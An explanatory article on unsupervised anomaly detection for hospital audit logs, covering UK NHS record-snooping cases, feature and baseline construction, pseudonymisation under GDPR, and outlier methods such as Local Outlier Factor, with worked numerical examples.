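# Unsupervised anomaly detection on hospital audit logs

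## What does a hospital audit log record, and why is it monitored?

Unsupervised anomaly detection on hospital audit logs looks for misuse of patient records. Hospital software adds a line to a log nearly every time a staff member opens or changes a patient's record. A machine-learning model uses months of these lines to build a statistical description of ordinary staff activity, then raises an alert when new activity differs greatly from it. The alerts go to IT security staff, who mainly look for intruders, or to privacy officers, who mainly look for colleagues reading records without a legitimate reason. "Unsupervised" means that nobody has labeled the past lines as proper or improper before training. Hospitals usually have to work this way because few have a reliable set of labeled examples.

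The logs come from the hospital information system, the software in which staff read and write patient records, order tests and view results. This is usually several programs. *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026), given to a public inquiry by the medical director of Nottingham University Hospitals, describes the five core systems that the trust has had. The trust is part of the National Health Service (NHS) and has about 90 wards and 19,000 staff. One system handled appointments, admissions, test orders and results. Another holds scanned paper notes. Staff use a third, Nervecentre, at the bedside for observations, prescriptions and bed allocation, and in October 2025 it took over the work of the first. A desktop program built in-house gives a combined view of the record, and a regional picture archive stores X-rays and scans. Doctors request blood tests and scans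 on screen, and laboratories and imaging departments send back the results for anyone with the right access to read.

Each system keeps its own log, so a search of one can miss people who appear only in another. During an investigation at the Nottingham trust, a concern arose that the first searches had not captured every relevant log (Shehmar, 2026, *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar*). The trust searched all the relevant systems again and found a further group of staff to look into.

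### One line of a log

*Density-Based Outlier Detection for Safeguarding Electronic Patient Record Systems* (Boddy, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) includes a few real audit log lines from a specialist hospital in Liverpool. This is the first.

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 28 February 2016, 00:00 | When the member of staff opened the record |
| Device | 362 | The computer |
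| User | 865 | The login |
| Routine | Pharmacy Orders | The part of the software in use |
| Patient | 58991 | Whose record it was |
| Duration | 54 | Seconds the record stayed on screen |
| Latest admission | 28 February 2016 | When the patient last came into hospital |
| Latest discharge | 29 February 2016 | When the patient last left |

At midnight, someone using login 865 had a newly admitted patient's drug orders on screen for 54 seconds. This is one of 1,007,727 accesses in the Liverpool data, made by 1,515 users over about 18 months, or roughly 1,900 a day in a fairly small hospital.

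Several fields need careful interpretation. The researchers replaced the original user, patient and device numbers with codes. They call this anonymising, but pseudonymising is more accurate, because the same code follows the same person through the whole file and anyone with the key could turn it back into a name. The duration counts for as long as the record is on screen, whether or not anyone is looking at it. Some entries exceed 16,000 seconds, nearly four and a half hours, possibly because users walked away from the computer. The routine field can list several screens in a row ("Assessment Forms | Visit History") with only one duration for all of them, so it is unclear how long the user spent on each.

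The discharge date is a day after the access, so it cannot have been in the line when the software first wrote it. It was presumably added later, when someone extracted the data. A model that scores accesses as they happen would not have the discharge date.

The sample's most important limitation is that it has no fields for the reason for the access or the person's job, ward or shift. A few minutes after midnight on the same night, login 677 opened assessment forms for two patients whose latest admissions were in 2008 and 2004. This could be snooping, or it could equally be a clerk catching up on old paperwork, and the log lines don't contain enough information to tell which.

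### Wide access, with checks afterwards

Most acute hospitals have much looser access controls than patient-by-patient permissions. Nottingham uses role-based access, in which a person's job determines which systems and functions they can use. Shehmar says the scheme "is not patient-specific". A doctor whose role includes reading records can read any patient's record without asking for further permission, and the log records the access.

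The argument for broad access to records is that staff may need them quickly. Arnold (2026), in *Curiosity is not an excuse*, writing as chief executive of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, notes that patients can move into a team's care at a moment's notice. Nobody can list in advance everyone who will need a record, and Shehmar says this is true even for planned treatment when the related administrative work is included. A doctor who cannot see an allergy or the last blood result may do serious harm within minutes. Since 2013, NHS confidentiality principles have also recognised that failing to share information can matter as much as failing to keep it private.

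Role-based access can still let staff open records they don't need. Hospitals sometimes define roles too broadly. Receptionists at the main entrance of one Nottingham hospital had the same access as receptionists on the wards, including clinical information they had no use for. The trust discovered this only while investigating something else. Even a correctly defined role does not show whether someone needs a particular record. Six days after three people died in an attack in the city, a doctor on a night shift in acute medicine opened the records of all three. The doctor's role allowed this, so people had to investigate whether there was a good reason.

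Break-glass controls are meant to close part of this gap. When a member of staff tries to open a restricted record, a prompt requires them to choose a reason from a list or confirm that the access is legitimate. The neighbouring mental health trust has software that can do this and can also lock records altogether, but Nottingham's software could do neither. Its old system could hide a patient's address and contact details, but the trust judged the setting too dangerous to use because it did not carry over to connected systems. Its new system had no built-in way to restrict a record, and in February 2026 the trust was still discussing the options with the supplier.

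A prompt that asks staff for a reason before they open a restricted record makes them pause and removes the excuse of having clicked by accident. But someone determined to look, or an intruder with a stolen password, can pick a plausible reason from the list, so somebody still has to check whether it was true. If the hospital restricts only the records of well-known patients, the prompt does not protect others, such as a nurse's neighbour. If it restricts every record, staff will see the prompt dozens of times a shift and will probably stop reading it.

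So the main safeguard is checking the log afterwards, which works only if someone does it. After the Nottingham attack on 13 June 2023, the trust first heard of a possible problem in October 2024, when a solicitor for the bereaved families had asked the neighbouring trust who had looked at the records. Nottingham searched its logs that November, but only for the neighbouring trust's employees. It found none, and the data protection office closed the case. In February 2025, 20 months after the attack, a senior doctor searched the same kind of log for anyone without a reason to open the records, and estimated 20 to 30 improper accesses on a first reading.

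### The 2026 cases

The Nottingham investigation is the best documented of the UK cases. According to Shehmar, 98 people had opened the records of the three who died. Managers gathered the facts on each case, and a review group judged 50 to be legitimate. The other 48 went to an outside investigator, and by February 2026 nine of them had been found to have no case to answer. Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations* reports that the first disciplinary hearings led to 11 dismissals, 12 final written warnings and two first written warnings, among doctors, nurses, other registered professionals and clerical staff. Dismissals had reached 15 by October, according to a Sky News report carried in One News Page's *More NHS staff sacked over attacks victims' records* (2026). A separate inquiry covering the people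 who survived the attack involves 164 staff. Of the first 139 cases, the trust cleared 79 and moved 60 to formal investigation.

In another case, about 40 staff at a Cambridgeshire hospital opened the records of a seriously injured child without proper justification, according to SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026). That figure comes from a short trade-press item about an investigation that had only just begun, and Nottingham's experience suggests it could well shrink. In September, The News International's *Ten NHS staff suspended after unauthorised access to medical records* (2026) reported that East Suffolk and North Essex NHS Foundation Trust had suspended ten people or taken them off duty over the records of a three-year-old who had died.

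Nationally, the ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) counts over 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations between 1 January and mid-October 2026. This figure excludes reports the ICO has yet to assess and incidents that hospitals did not notice, so it is better read as a minimum. The regulator has also asked health leaders for personal assurance about their safeguards. Criminal cases are much rarer, and the ICO has prosecuted 16 healthcare staff in the past decade. Arnold calls improper access rare, and it surely is relative to total accesses, since one modest hospital logs well over half a million a year.

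Since the investigation began, a senior Nottingham doctor has checked the log for the victims' records every fortnight and has found nothing further. This works well for six patients whose names are widely known, but it doesn't help a patient whose ex-husband works in outpatients, because nobody knows to check that patient's record. Shehmar says the trust's databases gain around 350 million rows a day, and although most of those will not be accesses, the log is still too large for staff to read in full. This is why there is interest in software that picks out the lines a person should read.

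### What a monitor may be looking for

The most ordinary kind of improper access is done out of curiosity. Many of the incidents that Nottingham's data protection officer has reported to the trust's audit committee since at least 2023 involved one person opening one record, such as a relative's. This kind of access lasts perhaps less than a minute and leaves a single line in the log, from the person's usual device during their usual shift. The only thing wrong with it is that the staff member has no work connection with the patient. Improper access to the record of a celebrity or a victim in the news is easier to spot, since dozens of people from unrelated departments may open the same record within days.

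A malicious lookup has a purpose, such as making money or finding someone who does not want to be found. In June 2026 the ICO cautioned a former healthcare worker in London over an offer to disclose medical information for financial gain. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident*, reported that the patient was the Princess of Wales. The log does not record motive, so this could look exactly like a lookup made out of curiosity.

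Bulk copying appears in the audit log as one login opening or exporting far more records than the job requires. SC Media also listed a case in which a Scottish health worker sent a spreadsheet of patient data from a maternity system to a personal email address. The audit log might record the export, but it would not record the email, so a hospital worried about copying also needs its email and network logs.

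An outsider may also obtain a clinician's password, for instance with a fake login page. Boddy and colleagues stress that ordinary access controls do not help here, because the software treats the intruder as an approved user. Any signs will be in how the account is used, such as an unfamiliar device, an unusual hour, or screens its real owner never opens.

IT security mainly handles stolen passwords and bulk copying, since it can lock the account and work out what data was taken. Curious and malicious lookups go to privacy officers, who first find out whether the colleague had a valid reason to look. In the NHS these are usually the information governance team and the Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for keeping patient information confidential. At Sherwood Forest Hospitals, near Nottingham, the information governance team watches alerts from a commercial monitoring product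 and consults digital specialists before anything goes to human resources. Both IT security and privacy officers deal with an employee who copies records in bulk. An intruder may change the whole pattern of a login's activity, while a nosy lookup barely alters it, so a method that detects one well may detect the other poorly.

### Scores, thresholds and alerts

A baseline is the model's description of normal activity for one person, a role, or a group of people who behave alike. A ward pharmacist's baseline might be 60 to 90 records a shift, nearly all of them drug orders, from the same three computers. The model gives new activity an anomaly score, which measures how far it is from the baseline. Any score above a threshold set by the hospital triggers an alert, which prompts a person to review the activity. An alert about legitimate activity is a false positive.

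Two measures of how well this works are precision, the share of alerts that concern improper access, and recall, the share of improper accesses that raise an alert. In a hypothetical month with 20 improper accesses, the model raises 100 alerts, and eight of them are right. Precision is 8% (8 of 100) and recall is 40% (8 of 20). If the hospital lowers the threshold so that the model catches 14 of the 20 but raises 700 alerts, recall rises to 70% and precision drops to 2%. A hospital can measure precision by following up its alerts. Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the improper accesses that raised no alert.

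An anomaly is statistically unusual activity, which is not necessarily misconduct. An access is improper when there is no care-related or other lawful work reason for it. A specialist called to a ward at three in the morning may properly open the record of a patient she has never met, even though the access is unusual. A nurse who reads a former partner's notes without a work reason is acting improperly, but if the partner is a patient on his ward, the access looks routine in the log. Training on past logs can make improper access harder to detect, because a model fitted to years in which receptionists routinely opened clinical notes will score that as normal.

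It can be hard to judge whether someone was justified in opening a record, even with all the facts. A barrister who reviewed the 50 cleared cases at Nottingham agreed with every decision, but pointed to an instance where someone had opened a record in good faith for teaching. The trust accepted that nothing improper had happened but still told the team not to do it again. In July 2025 Shehmar doubted that automated checking would work, because matching a patient's condition to a colleague's role takes clinical knowledge. Six months later the trust agreed to pay for a monitoring system and to work out how many people it would need to follow up the alerts.

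## How are old, anonymised logs turned into a baseline of normal activity?

A baseline is a set of numbers, computed from months of log lines, that describes how a person, a role or a whole hospital usually works. To build one, a data team cleans the log, decides what each row of the training table will represent, computes a few measurements for each row and puts them on a common scale. These choices, made before any algorithm runs, determine much of what the finished model can detect.

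### Cleaning the log

Some activity in a hospital log is automated. Hasel Mehri, Wester and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Privilege Misuse in Access Control through Anomaly Detection*, built profiles of doctors from one month of accesses at a hospital in the Netherlands, and two of the accounts profiled as doctors turned out to be bots. Their weekly counts ran to about 1,900 requests, compared with 112 in the most common pattern among the human doctors. If a team misses such accounts, its baseline will overstate how busy a doctor can be.

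Other cleaning is more tedious. The same nurse may have one login in the prescribing system and another in the scan archive, and unless someone links them, each login shows only part of her work. Software sometimes writes the same log entry twice. When the clocks go back in October, one hour repeats, so the night staff seem to do two hours of work in one.

The team also has to remove fields whose values did not exist at the time of access, such as the discharge date in the Liverpool log. The Dutch log had a similar problem with a field for when the user was last active. On most lines, this was close to the data extraction date, so the researchers dropped the field.

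### What one row stands for

A row in the model's input can describe a single access, a session (everything between logging in and logging out), one person's day, or one person over the whole period. Longer units give the model more context and a steadier picture of the person, but they average out single odd events that shorter units would keep visible.

Boddy and colleagues computed one row for each login, patient, device and type of screen over all 18 months of the Liverpool data. Each row holds eleven numbers. For a login, one is how often it appears, and the other ten summarise how long records stayed on screen: the mean, median, mode, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, two quartiles and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The rows leave out the hour and the department. If a clerk with 3,000 accesses spends 50 seconds on a neighbour's record, the count in the clerk's row goes up by one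 and the other numbers barely change.

Hasel Mehri and colleagues scored single requests, but gave each one running counts of the same doctor's requests in that hour, day and week. The counts add some context to each row without obscuring the individual request.

Counting each person's activity by day is a common compromise, but in a hospital it splits night shifts at midnight. Counting by shift avoids this if the team has the rota.

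### Ten log lines become seven numbers

Here is an invented Tuesday for login 412, a nurse on Ward 7 who normally works days.

| Time | Device | Screen | Action | Patient (ward) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:12 | Ward 7, PC 31 | Observations | Write | A (7) | 40 |
| 07:15 | Ward 7, PC 31 | Drug chart | Write | A (7) | 65 |
| 07:15 | Ward 7, PC 31 | Drug chart | Write | A (7) | 65 |
| 08:40 | Ward 7, PC 31 | Observations | Write | B (7) | 35 |
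| 09:05 | Ward 7, PC 33 | Drug chart | Write | C (7) | 80 |
| 10:30 | Ward 7, PC 33 | Test results | Read | B (7) | 5,400 |
| 13:20 | Ward 7, PC 31 | Observations | Write | D (7) | 30 |
| 13:50 | Ward 7, PC 31 | Discharge letter | Write | C (7) | 240 |
| 16:10 | Ward 7, PC 31 | Observations | Write | A (7) | 45 |
| 21:48 | Outside connection | Test results | Read | E (maternity) | 50 |

The team removes the third line because it duplicates the second, leaving nine accesses. The access at 10:30 is logged as 5,400 seconds, or an hour and a half, probably because the nurse walked away from the screen. This one entry would raise the mean duration to 665 seconds. The team uses the median, the middle value when the durations are sorted, because the entry raises it only from 47.5 to 50 seconds.

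The remaining measurements are counts and proportions. The nurse made nine accesses to five patients. One of the nine (0.11) fell outside 07:00 to 19:00, and two (0.22) only read the record. One came through an outside connection, and one concerned a patient in another department. Each measurement is a feature, and together they form the day's feature vector, (9, 5, 0.11, 50, 0.22, 1, 1).

These numbers are not yet comparable. A difference of ten seconds is trivial, while a difference of ten outside connections would be alarming, and an algorithm that measures plain distance treats them alike. Boddy and colleagues describe two common remedies. Min-max scaling squeezes each feature into the range 0 to 1 using its smallest and largest values. It copes badly with extremes. If a column runs from 0 to 16,000 seconds, a one-minute access becomes 0.004 and a five-minute access 0.019, and most ordinary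 variation vanishes. The other method, the z-score, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical value lies from the average:

z = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

A z-score of 0 is average and a z-score of 3 is far above average. The score depends heavily on whose activity is used to calculate the average and standard deviation.

### Own history, colleagues or the whole hospital

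The table scores the nurse's Tuesday against three invented baselines. Each cell gives the average, the standard deviation in brackets, and the z-score.

| Feature | Tuesday | Own past shifts | All ward nurses | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accesses | 9 | 10 (2): −0.5 | 12 (4): −0.8 | 20 (15): −0.7 |
| Different patients | 5 | 5 (1): 0 | 6 (2): −0.5 | 15 (12): −0.8 |
| Share outside 07:00–19:00 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.03): +3.0 | 0.30 (0.40): −0.5 | 0.20 (0.35): −0.3 |
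| Median seconds | 50 | 50 (10): 0 | 45 (15): +0.3 | 60 (50): −0.2 |
| Share that only read | 0.22 | 0.25 (0.10): −0.3 | 0.30 (0.15): −0.5 | 0.60 (0.30): −1.3 |
| Outside connections | 1 | 0.05 (0.2): +4.8 | 0.1 (0.3): +3.0 | 1.5 (3): −0.2 |
| Other departments' patients | 1 | 0.2 (0.4): +2.0 | 0.5 (0.5): +1.0 | 4 (6): −0.5 |

With a threshold of 2.5 on any one feature, the day raises an alert when compared with the nurse's own history or with other ward nurses, but not when compared with the hospital as a whole. The log is consistent with the nurse reading her sister's results at home at 21:48, but also with her following up a patient from an extra shift she worked on maternity that week.

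The z-score of +4.8 also makes the event look rarer than it is. An average of 0.05 outside connections a day means that this nurse connects from outside on about one working day in twenty, whereas a value that extreme on a bell curve would occur less than once in a million days. Features that are nearly always zero produce very high z-scores for fairly ordinary events.

A baseline built from a person's own history is the most sensitive of these, but it flags any change in behaviour as suspicious. Someone who moves from surgery to maternity departs from their old baseline on the first morning. A doctor on call one night in eight looks abnormal on those nights if the training months contained few of them. New starters have no history to build a baseline from, while float staff, who fill gaps on whichever ward is short, have such varied histories that almost any activity fits.

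Comparing people with a peer group gives new starters a baseline from their first day, so a new ward nurse can be compared with other ward nurses. It works less well for people whose job title doesn't reflect what they do. An infection control nurse reads records on every ward, so their activity looks very unusual when compared with that of ward nurses. Agency and float staff belong to no ward in particular, and people who change ward stay in the wrong group until somebody updates the staff list. On-call doctors stand out among colleagues who mostly work days. The hospital also needs to know everyone's role, which the Liverpool log does not include.

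A single baseline for the whole hospital doesn't require data on each user's role or past activity, so new starters, agency nurses and people who change ward mostly don't trigger alerts. Instead, it flags people whose jobs involve unusual activity, such as an on-call doctor covering six wards at night or a bed manager who opens hundreds of records a day. It misses nosy lookups by people who open few records.

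### Seven patterns from a Dutch hospital

Hasel Mehri and colleagues combined the individual and group approaches. Their data covered 447,877 events by 1,522 users in the treating doctor role. They built the profiles from 95% of the requests that the hospital's access rules had granted and kept the other 5% for testing.

The researchers kept or derived seven features from the log's twelve fields: day or night, working day or not, hospital division, wall network socket, and the three running counts. They left out the patient number because it only identifies the patient, without giving their illness or ward, and including it made the patterns blurrier.

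They then used clustering, which sorts similar rows into groups without predefining the groups. The best-known method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each row to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until little changes. K-means needs numbers, but wall sockets are categories, and giving each of the 2,667 sockets its own yes-or-no column made the sockets outweigh everything else. So the researchers used k-prototypes, a variant that handles categories and numbers together. They tried between 2 and 16 clusters and chose seven, because adding more improved the fit only slightly.

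Two of the seven belonged to the bots. These are the other five.

| Pattern | Average requests per day | Accesses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day, daytime, ordinary volume | 27 | 234,161 | 1,504 |
| Working day, daytime, high volume | 68 | 106,717 | 262 |
| Working day, night | 37 | 23,508 | 569 |
| Weekend, daytime | 21 | 17,974 | 455 |
| Weekend, night | 24 | 7,232 | 277 |

A doctor's profile is the set of patterns that include at least one of that doctor's accesses. For a new request, the system finds the three most similar requests in the training data, assigns the new request the pattern that most of them have, and raises an alert if that pattern is not in the doctor's profile. Because the patterns come from everybody's accesses, a doctor with few accesses can still have a usable profile. For new doctors, the researchers suggest the ordinary daytime pattern as a default,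 since all but 18 of the 1,522 users had it.

The system raised six alerts on 21,266 held-out requests, which the researchers assumed to be legitimate. It also caught 5,124 (72%) of 7,092 anomalous requests that they invented, but detection rates varied widely by type of anomaly. The system caught all 317 night requests by people who never worked nights and all 241 weekend requests by people who never worked weekends. It caught 4,486 of the 5,991 that simulated unusually heavy use, since the first requests in a burst still look normal. It caught only 80 of 465 requests from unusual locations and none of the 78 on an unusual weekday.

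The perfect scores came from an easy test. The researchers hand-picked users who did not already behave in the simulated way, and each human pattern covers only day or only night, and only working days or only weekends. A night request by someone with no night pattern was therefore almost bound to raise an alert. In practice, the profile lists the kinds of shift a doctor worked that month, plus a rough idea of volume. It could catch a thief using a stolen password at three in the morning, but not a doctor who opens a neighbour's record at two on a Tuesday afternoon, because nearly every doctor has a weekday daytime pattern.

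The researchers also ran the system on 15,572 real uses of the hospital's break-glass control. It marked 23 as anomalous, 19 of them at night, but nobody knows whether any of the 23 was improper. It could not score another 16 because the eight doctors who made them had no profile.

### When snooping is part of the past

Training on old logs assumes that misuse is too rare in them to affect the averages. Hasel Mehri and colleagues trained on requests that the access rules had granted, but in a hospital with broad roles those rules also allow most snooping. The assumption is probably safe across a whole hospital. It is much weaker for one person, because habitual misuse can make up a large part of that person's history.

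Suppose a receptionist has for two years opened an average of three records a day of people with no appointment at the clinic, with a standard deviation of 1. A day with four such lookups has a z-score of only +1.0 against the receptionist's own history. A colleague who averages 0.1 a day, with a standard deviation of 0.3, looks up one such patient for a good reason and scores +3.0. The system wrongly flags the colleague and misses the receptionist.

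Comparing a user with a peer group helps as long as the habit is unusual in that group. If one receptionist in a group of 20 has the habit and the other 19 behave like the careful colleague, the day with four lookups scores about +5 against the group. If ten of the 20 have it, the same day scores about +1.5. In a department where everyone looks up everyone, these lookups don't stand out.

The Dutch rule is especially lenient because one access in the training month is enough to make a pattern normal for a doctor. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest requiring a minimum share of the person's accesses instead. That would remove some old misuse from the profile, but also legitimate rare activity, such as a doctor's cover shift one night a month. Most snoopers would not need to manipulate the baseline, but the researchers also point out that an insider who understands the system could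 do so, either by flooding the log with requests until the patterns no longer distinguish people, or by shaping improper requests to resemble a normal group.

Before training, a hospital can delete only the incidents it has already found, so any others stay in the data. The Nottingham trust took 20 months to find the incidents in its most notorious case.

### Why a coded log is not an anonymous one

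Published baselines are often built from data described as anonymised, such as the coded Liverpool log. Each login, such as 865, must keep the same code throughout the log so that its whole history can be linked to form a baseline.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, information is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and the law does not apply to anonymous information. Pseudonymised information, such as the Liverpool log, is still personal data for anyone who has the key to the codes.

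A person can be identified without a name if someone can single them out, meaning distinguish them from everyone else in a way that would allow them to be treated differently. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, proposes three tests in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data passes if it contains no unique combination of details about one individual, nobody can link it to other data about the same individual, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from it. Data that fails any of these tests needs further analysis before anyone may call it anonymous.

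A log like Liverpool's does badly on all of them. The EDPB defines a "record" as everything in the data about one individual, even when it covers many lines, and the larger the record, the more likely it is to be unique. Eighteen months of one pharmacist's accesses are very unlikely to match anyone else's. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), writing about security in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, likewise observe that the traces staff leave in a log can be assembled into a unique profile of each of them.

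Linking is not hard either. The file has real dates and times, so a colleague who remembers a particular drug order at midnight could find the line, read off the code and follow that login through the rest of the data. Each line also concerns a patient. The patient with code 14067 was last in hospital on 28 September 2004, a date a relative may well remember. As for inference, the EDPB gives the example of phone locations without names. If one user spends every weekday night in the same residential building and every weekday from nine to five in the same commercial building, the tracks reveal a home and a workplace. Inside a hospital, device numbers and times similarly show where a person works, when their shifts start and when they were away.

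The EDPB also tells organisations to avoid words like "anonymous" and "de-identified" when people are still identifiable. Following this advice would mean changing the wording in much of the research on hospital logs.

### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

Whether coded data is personal can depend on who holds it. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could match to a name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy rules in EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might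 receive their comments. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

The court held that the comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it could not undo the coding or work out who wrote the comments by cross-checking with other information. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collects it, at the time of collection, so the SRB was not exempt even if Deloitte could not identify the commenters. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, whose definition of personal data the court treats as essentially the same as the GDPR's.

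The court did not decide whether Deloitte met those conditions. It sent the case back to a lower court, and both parties then withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*.

An EU hospital that keeps the key, or the original log, holds personal data however carefully it has coded the copy. A university that receives the copy and decides for itself what to study may be in Deloitte's position, if it really cannot identify anyone. Exact times and admission dates make that harder to argue. On the EDPB's reading, a software company that trains a model on the hospital's instructions is not in that position, because a company processing data for another organisation must judge whether the data is personal from that organisation's standpoint. UK hospitals fall under the UK's own version of the GDPR, and UK courts may consider the ruling but need not follow it.

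The law may still change. The European Commission included its own interpretation of the judgment in the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law. The Council, which represents the member states, rejected that approach in February 2026 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*). In October the Council agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

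### An alert needs a person at the end of it

The monitoring would not be anonymous even if the training data were. A privacy officer has to find the person who opened an unusual record and ask why, so an alert that can't be traced to anyone is useless. The EDPB considers data clearly not anonymous when an organisation uses it to evaluate a specific individual, which is the purpose of an alert.

Anonymity would also rule out the most sensitive kind of baseline, which is a person's own history. If the hospital destroys the list that connects code 865 to a pharmacist, it can no longer compare that pharmacist's live activity with the history of code 865. It can still use group patterns, for example that ward pharmacists open 60 to 90 records a shift. Giving everyone a new code each day has the same effect, since no history then lasts longer than a day. A hospital that wants personal baselines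 therefore has to keep personal data throughout, and each baseline ("login 412 works days and almost never connects from outside") itself describes an employee.

Replacing names with codes is still useful. The model can run on the codes, and the people who first review its output can see codes too. Someone else holds the key and uses it only when an alert seems to warrant an inquiry, so fewer people learn that a colleague was flagged. The hospital's other legal duties still apply.

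### What the codes take away

Removing identities most hampers detection of the most ordinary kind of snooping, such as a nurse opening the record of a relative or neighbour, because the logs no longer contain the family ties or addresses that could reveal the connection. Without the shift rota, the model cannot tell a doctor on call at three in the morning from one who should be at home. It also needs a list of who is caring for whom to tell a specialist's legitimate visit to an unfamiliar ward from snooping.

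Hospital staff can preserve some of the information that anonymisation removes by recording how each employee and patient are connected before replacing names with codes. For example, they can compare the two home addresses, write "same address: yes" or "no" in a new column, and delete the addresses. They can do the same for "on shift" and "patient on this person's ward". The model then gets the most important facts without any names.

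Every column like "same address" makes the rows more distinctive and the file more sensitive. If the row for login 412 and patient 30771 has "same address: yes", anyone who identifies the nurse behind the login also learns that someone in her household is a patient, and which screens she opened to read about them.

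## How do outlier methods find staff who differ from their peers?

Outlier methods treat each member of staff as a point, with features such as accesses per shift as its coordinates, and give a high score to points that lie apart from the others. They can work without a list of who does which job, which a peer-group baseline normally needs, so they are attractive for a log like Liverpool's that has no job titles. Three of the best known are Local Outlier Factor, DBSCAN and Isolation Forest, and researchers have run the first two on the Liverpool log.

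### Local Outlier Factor, step by step

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) designed it in *LOF* to score how unusual each point is instead of labelling it an outlier or not.

Suppose five staff open 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20 records in a shift. With only one feature, the distance d between two people is the difference between their counts. With several features, analysts usually use the straight-line distance. The analyst also chooses k, the number of nearest neighbours to compare each person with, which is 2 in this example.

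The first step is to compute each person's k-distance, which is the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 2, the person with 12 records has a k-distance of 1, because the two nearest neighbours, at 11 and 13, are both 1 away. The person with 20 records has a k-distance of 8, because the two nearest neighbours are at 13 (7 away) and 12 (8 away).

The second step is the reachability distance from a person p to a neighbour o:

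reach-dist(p, o) = the larger of k-distance(o) and d(p, o)

The distance from 12 to 13 counts as 2 because 2 is the k-distance of the person with 13. Rounding up in this way stops tiny differences inside a tight group from having a large effect on the result. It doesn't change the distances for the person with 20, because the distance to each neighbour is already larger than that neighbour's k-distance.

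The third step turns distances into a density:

density(p) = 1 ÷ (average reach-dist from p to its k nearest neighbours)

Finally, LOF divides the neighbours' density by the person's own:

LOF(p) = (average density of p's k nearest neighbours) ÷ density(p)

| Records opened | Two nearest | k-distance | Reachability distances | Density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11, 12 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 | 1.0 |
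| 11 | 10, 12 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 11, 13 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 13 | 12, 11 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 13, 12 | 8 | 7, 8 | 1 ÷ 7.5 = 0.13 | 5.0 |

A score near 1 means that a person's surroundings are about as crowded as their neighbours', and a score of 5.0 means that they are five times as sparse. The fifth person may be a nurse covering two wards, who would naturally open nearly twice as many records as a colleague covering one, or she may have opened eight records she had no reason to open, and the counts would be the same in both cases.

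### Why a local comparison suits a hospital

If four bed managers who open 180, 200, 220 and 240 records join the group, the average across all nine people is about 101 and the standard deviation about 99. The nurse with 20 records then has a z-score of −0.8, closer to the average than her four ward colleagues, who are at about −0.9. The busiest bed manager, who is doing an ordinary day's work, is furthest from the average, at +1.4.

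LOF handles this better. The nurse still scores 5.0, because her two nearest neighbours are the colleagues with 12 and 13. Each bed manager scores 1.0, because the bed managers are all spaced 20 records apart. That gap would be very large among ward nurses but is normal among bed managers.

Breunig and colleagues describe 502 points on a plane, with 400 in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight cluster, and two strays. One stray lies just outside the tight cluster, closer to it than the members of the loose cluster lie to one another. No single distance cut-off can pick out that stray without also picking out members of the loose cluster. Boddy and colleagues chose the local outlier factor (LOF) for this reason, since a hospital has many roles.

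LOF compares each person with others who have similar figures, and these may not be colleagues. If a receptionist spends her evenings reading clinical notes, her figures may come to resemble a junior doctor's. LOF will then compare her with junior doctors and may give her a normal score, near 1. A staff list would group her with other receptionists, among whom she stands out. As in a peer group, a shared bad habit can also hide misuse. If more than k people have the habit, they may be each other's nearest neighbours and all score about 1.

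### How much depends on k

In the five-person example, raising k from 2 to 3 cuts the busy nurse's score from 5.0 to 3.1. At k = 4 it falls to 0.96, and she looks slightly more normal than average. This happens because, with four neighbours each, everyone in the group is a neighbour of everyone else, so the nurse's distance from her colleagues lowers all of their densities.

Five people are too few for a fair test, but k matters in larger groups as well. Breunig and colleagues found that the highest score can rise and fall as k increases, even in data drawn from a single bell curve. With k below 10, some points in evenly distributed data can score well above 1, although none is unusual. They suggest computing the score for a range of k values and keeping each point's highest score. They advise starting the range at 10 or above, and report that starting between 10 and 20 worked well on most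 of their datasets.

If k is 20 and a specialist team has six members, most of each member's 20 nearest neighbours must come from other teams, so the whole team can score high just because it is small. A low k avoids this but makes the scores more erratic.

### DBSCAN: whoever is left over

DBSCAN groups points into dense clusters and treats the remaining points as outliers, or noise. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, counting itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of one another join the same cluster. A point that lies within the radius of a core point but has too few neighbours to be one is a border point, and it also joins the cluster.

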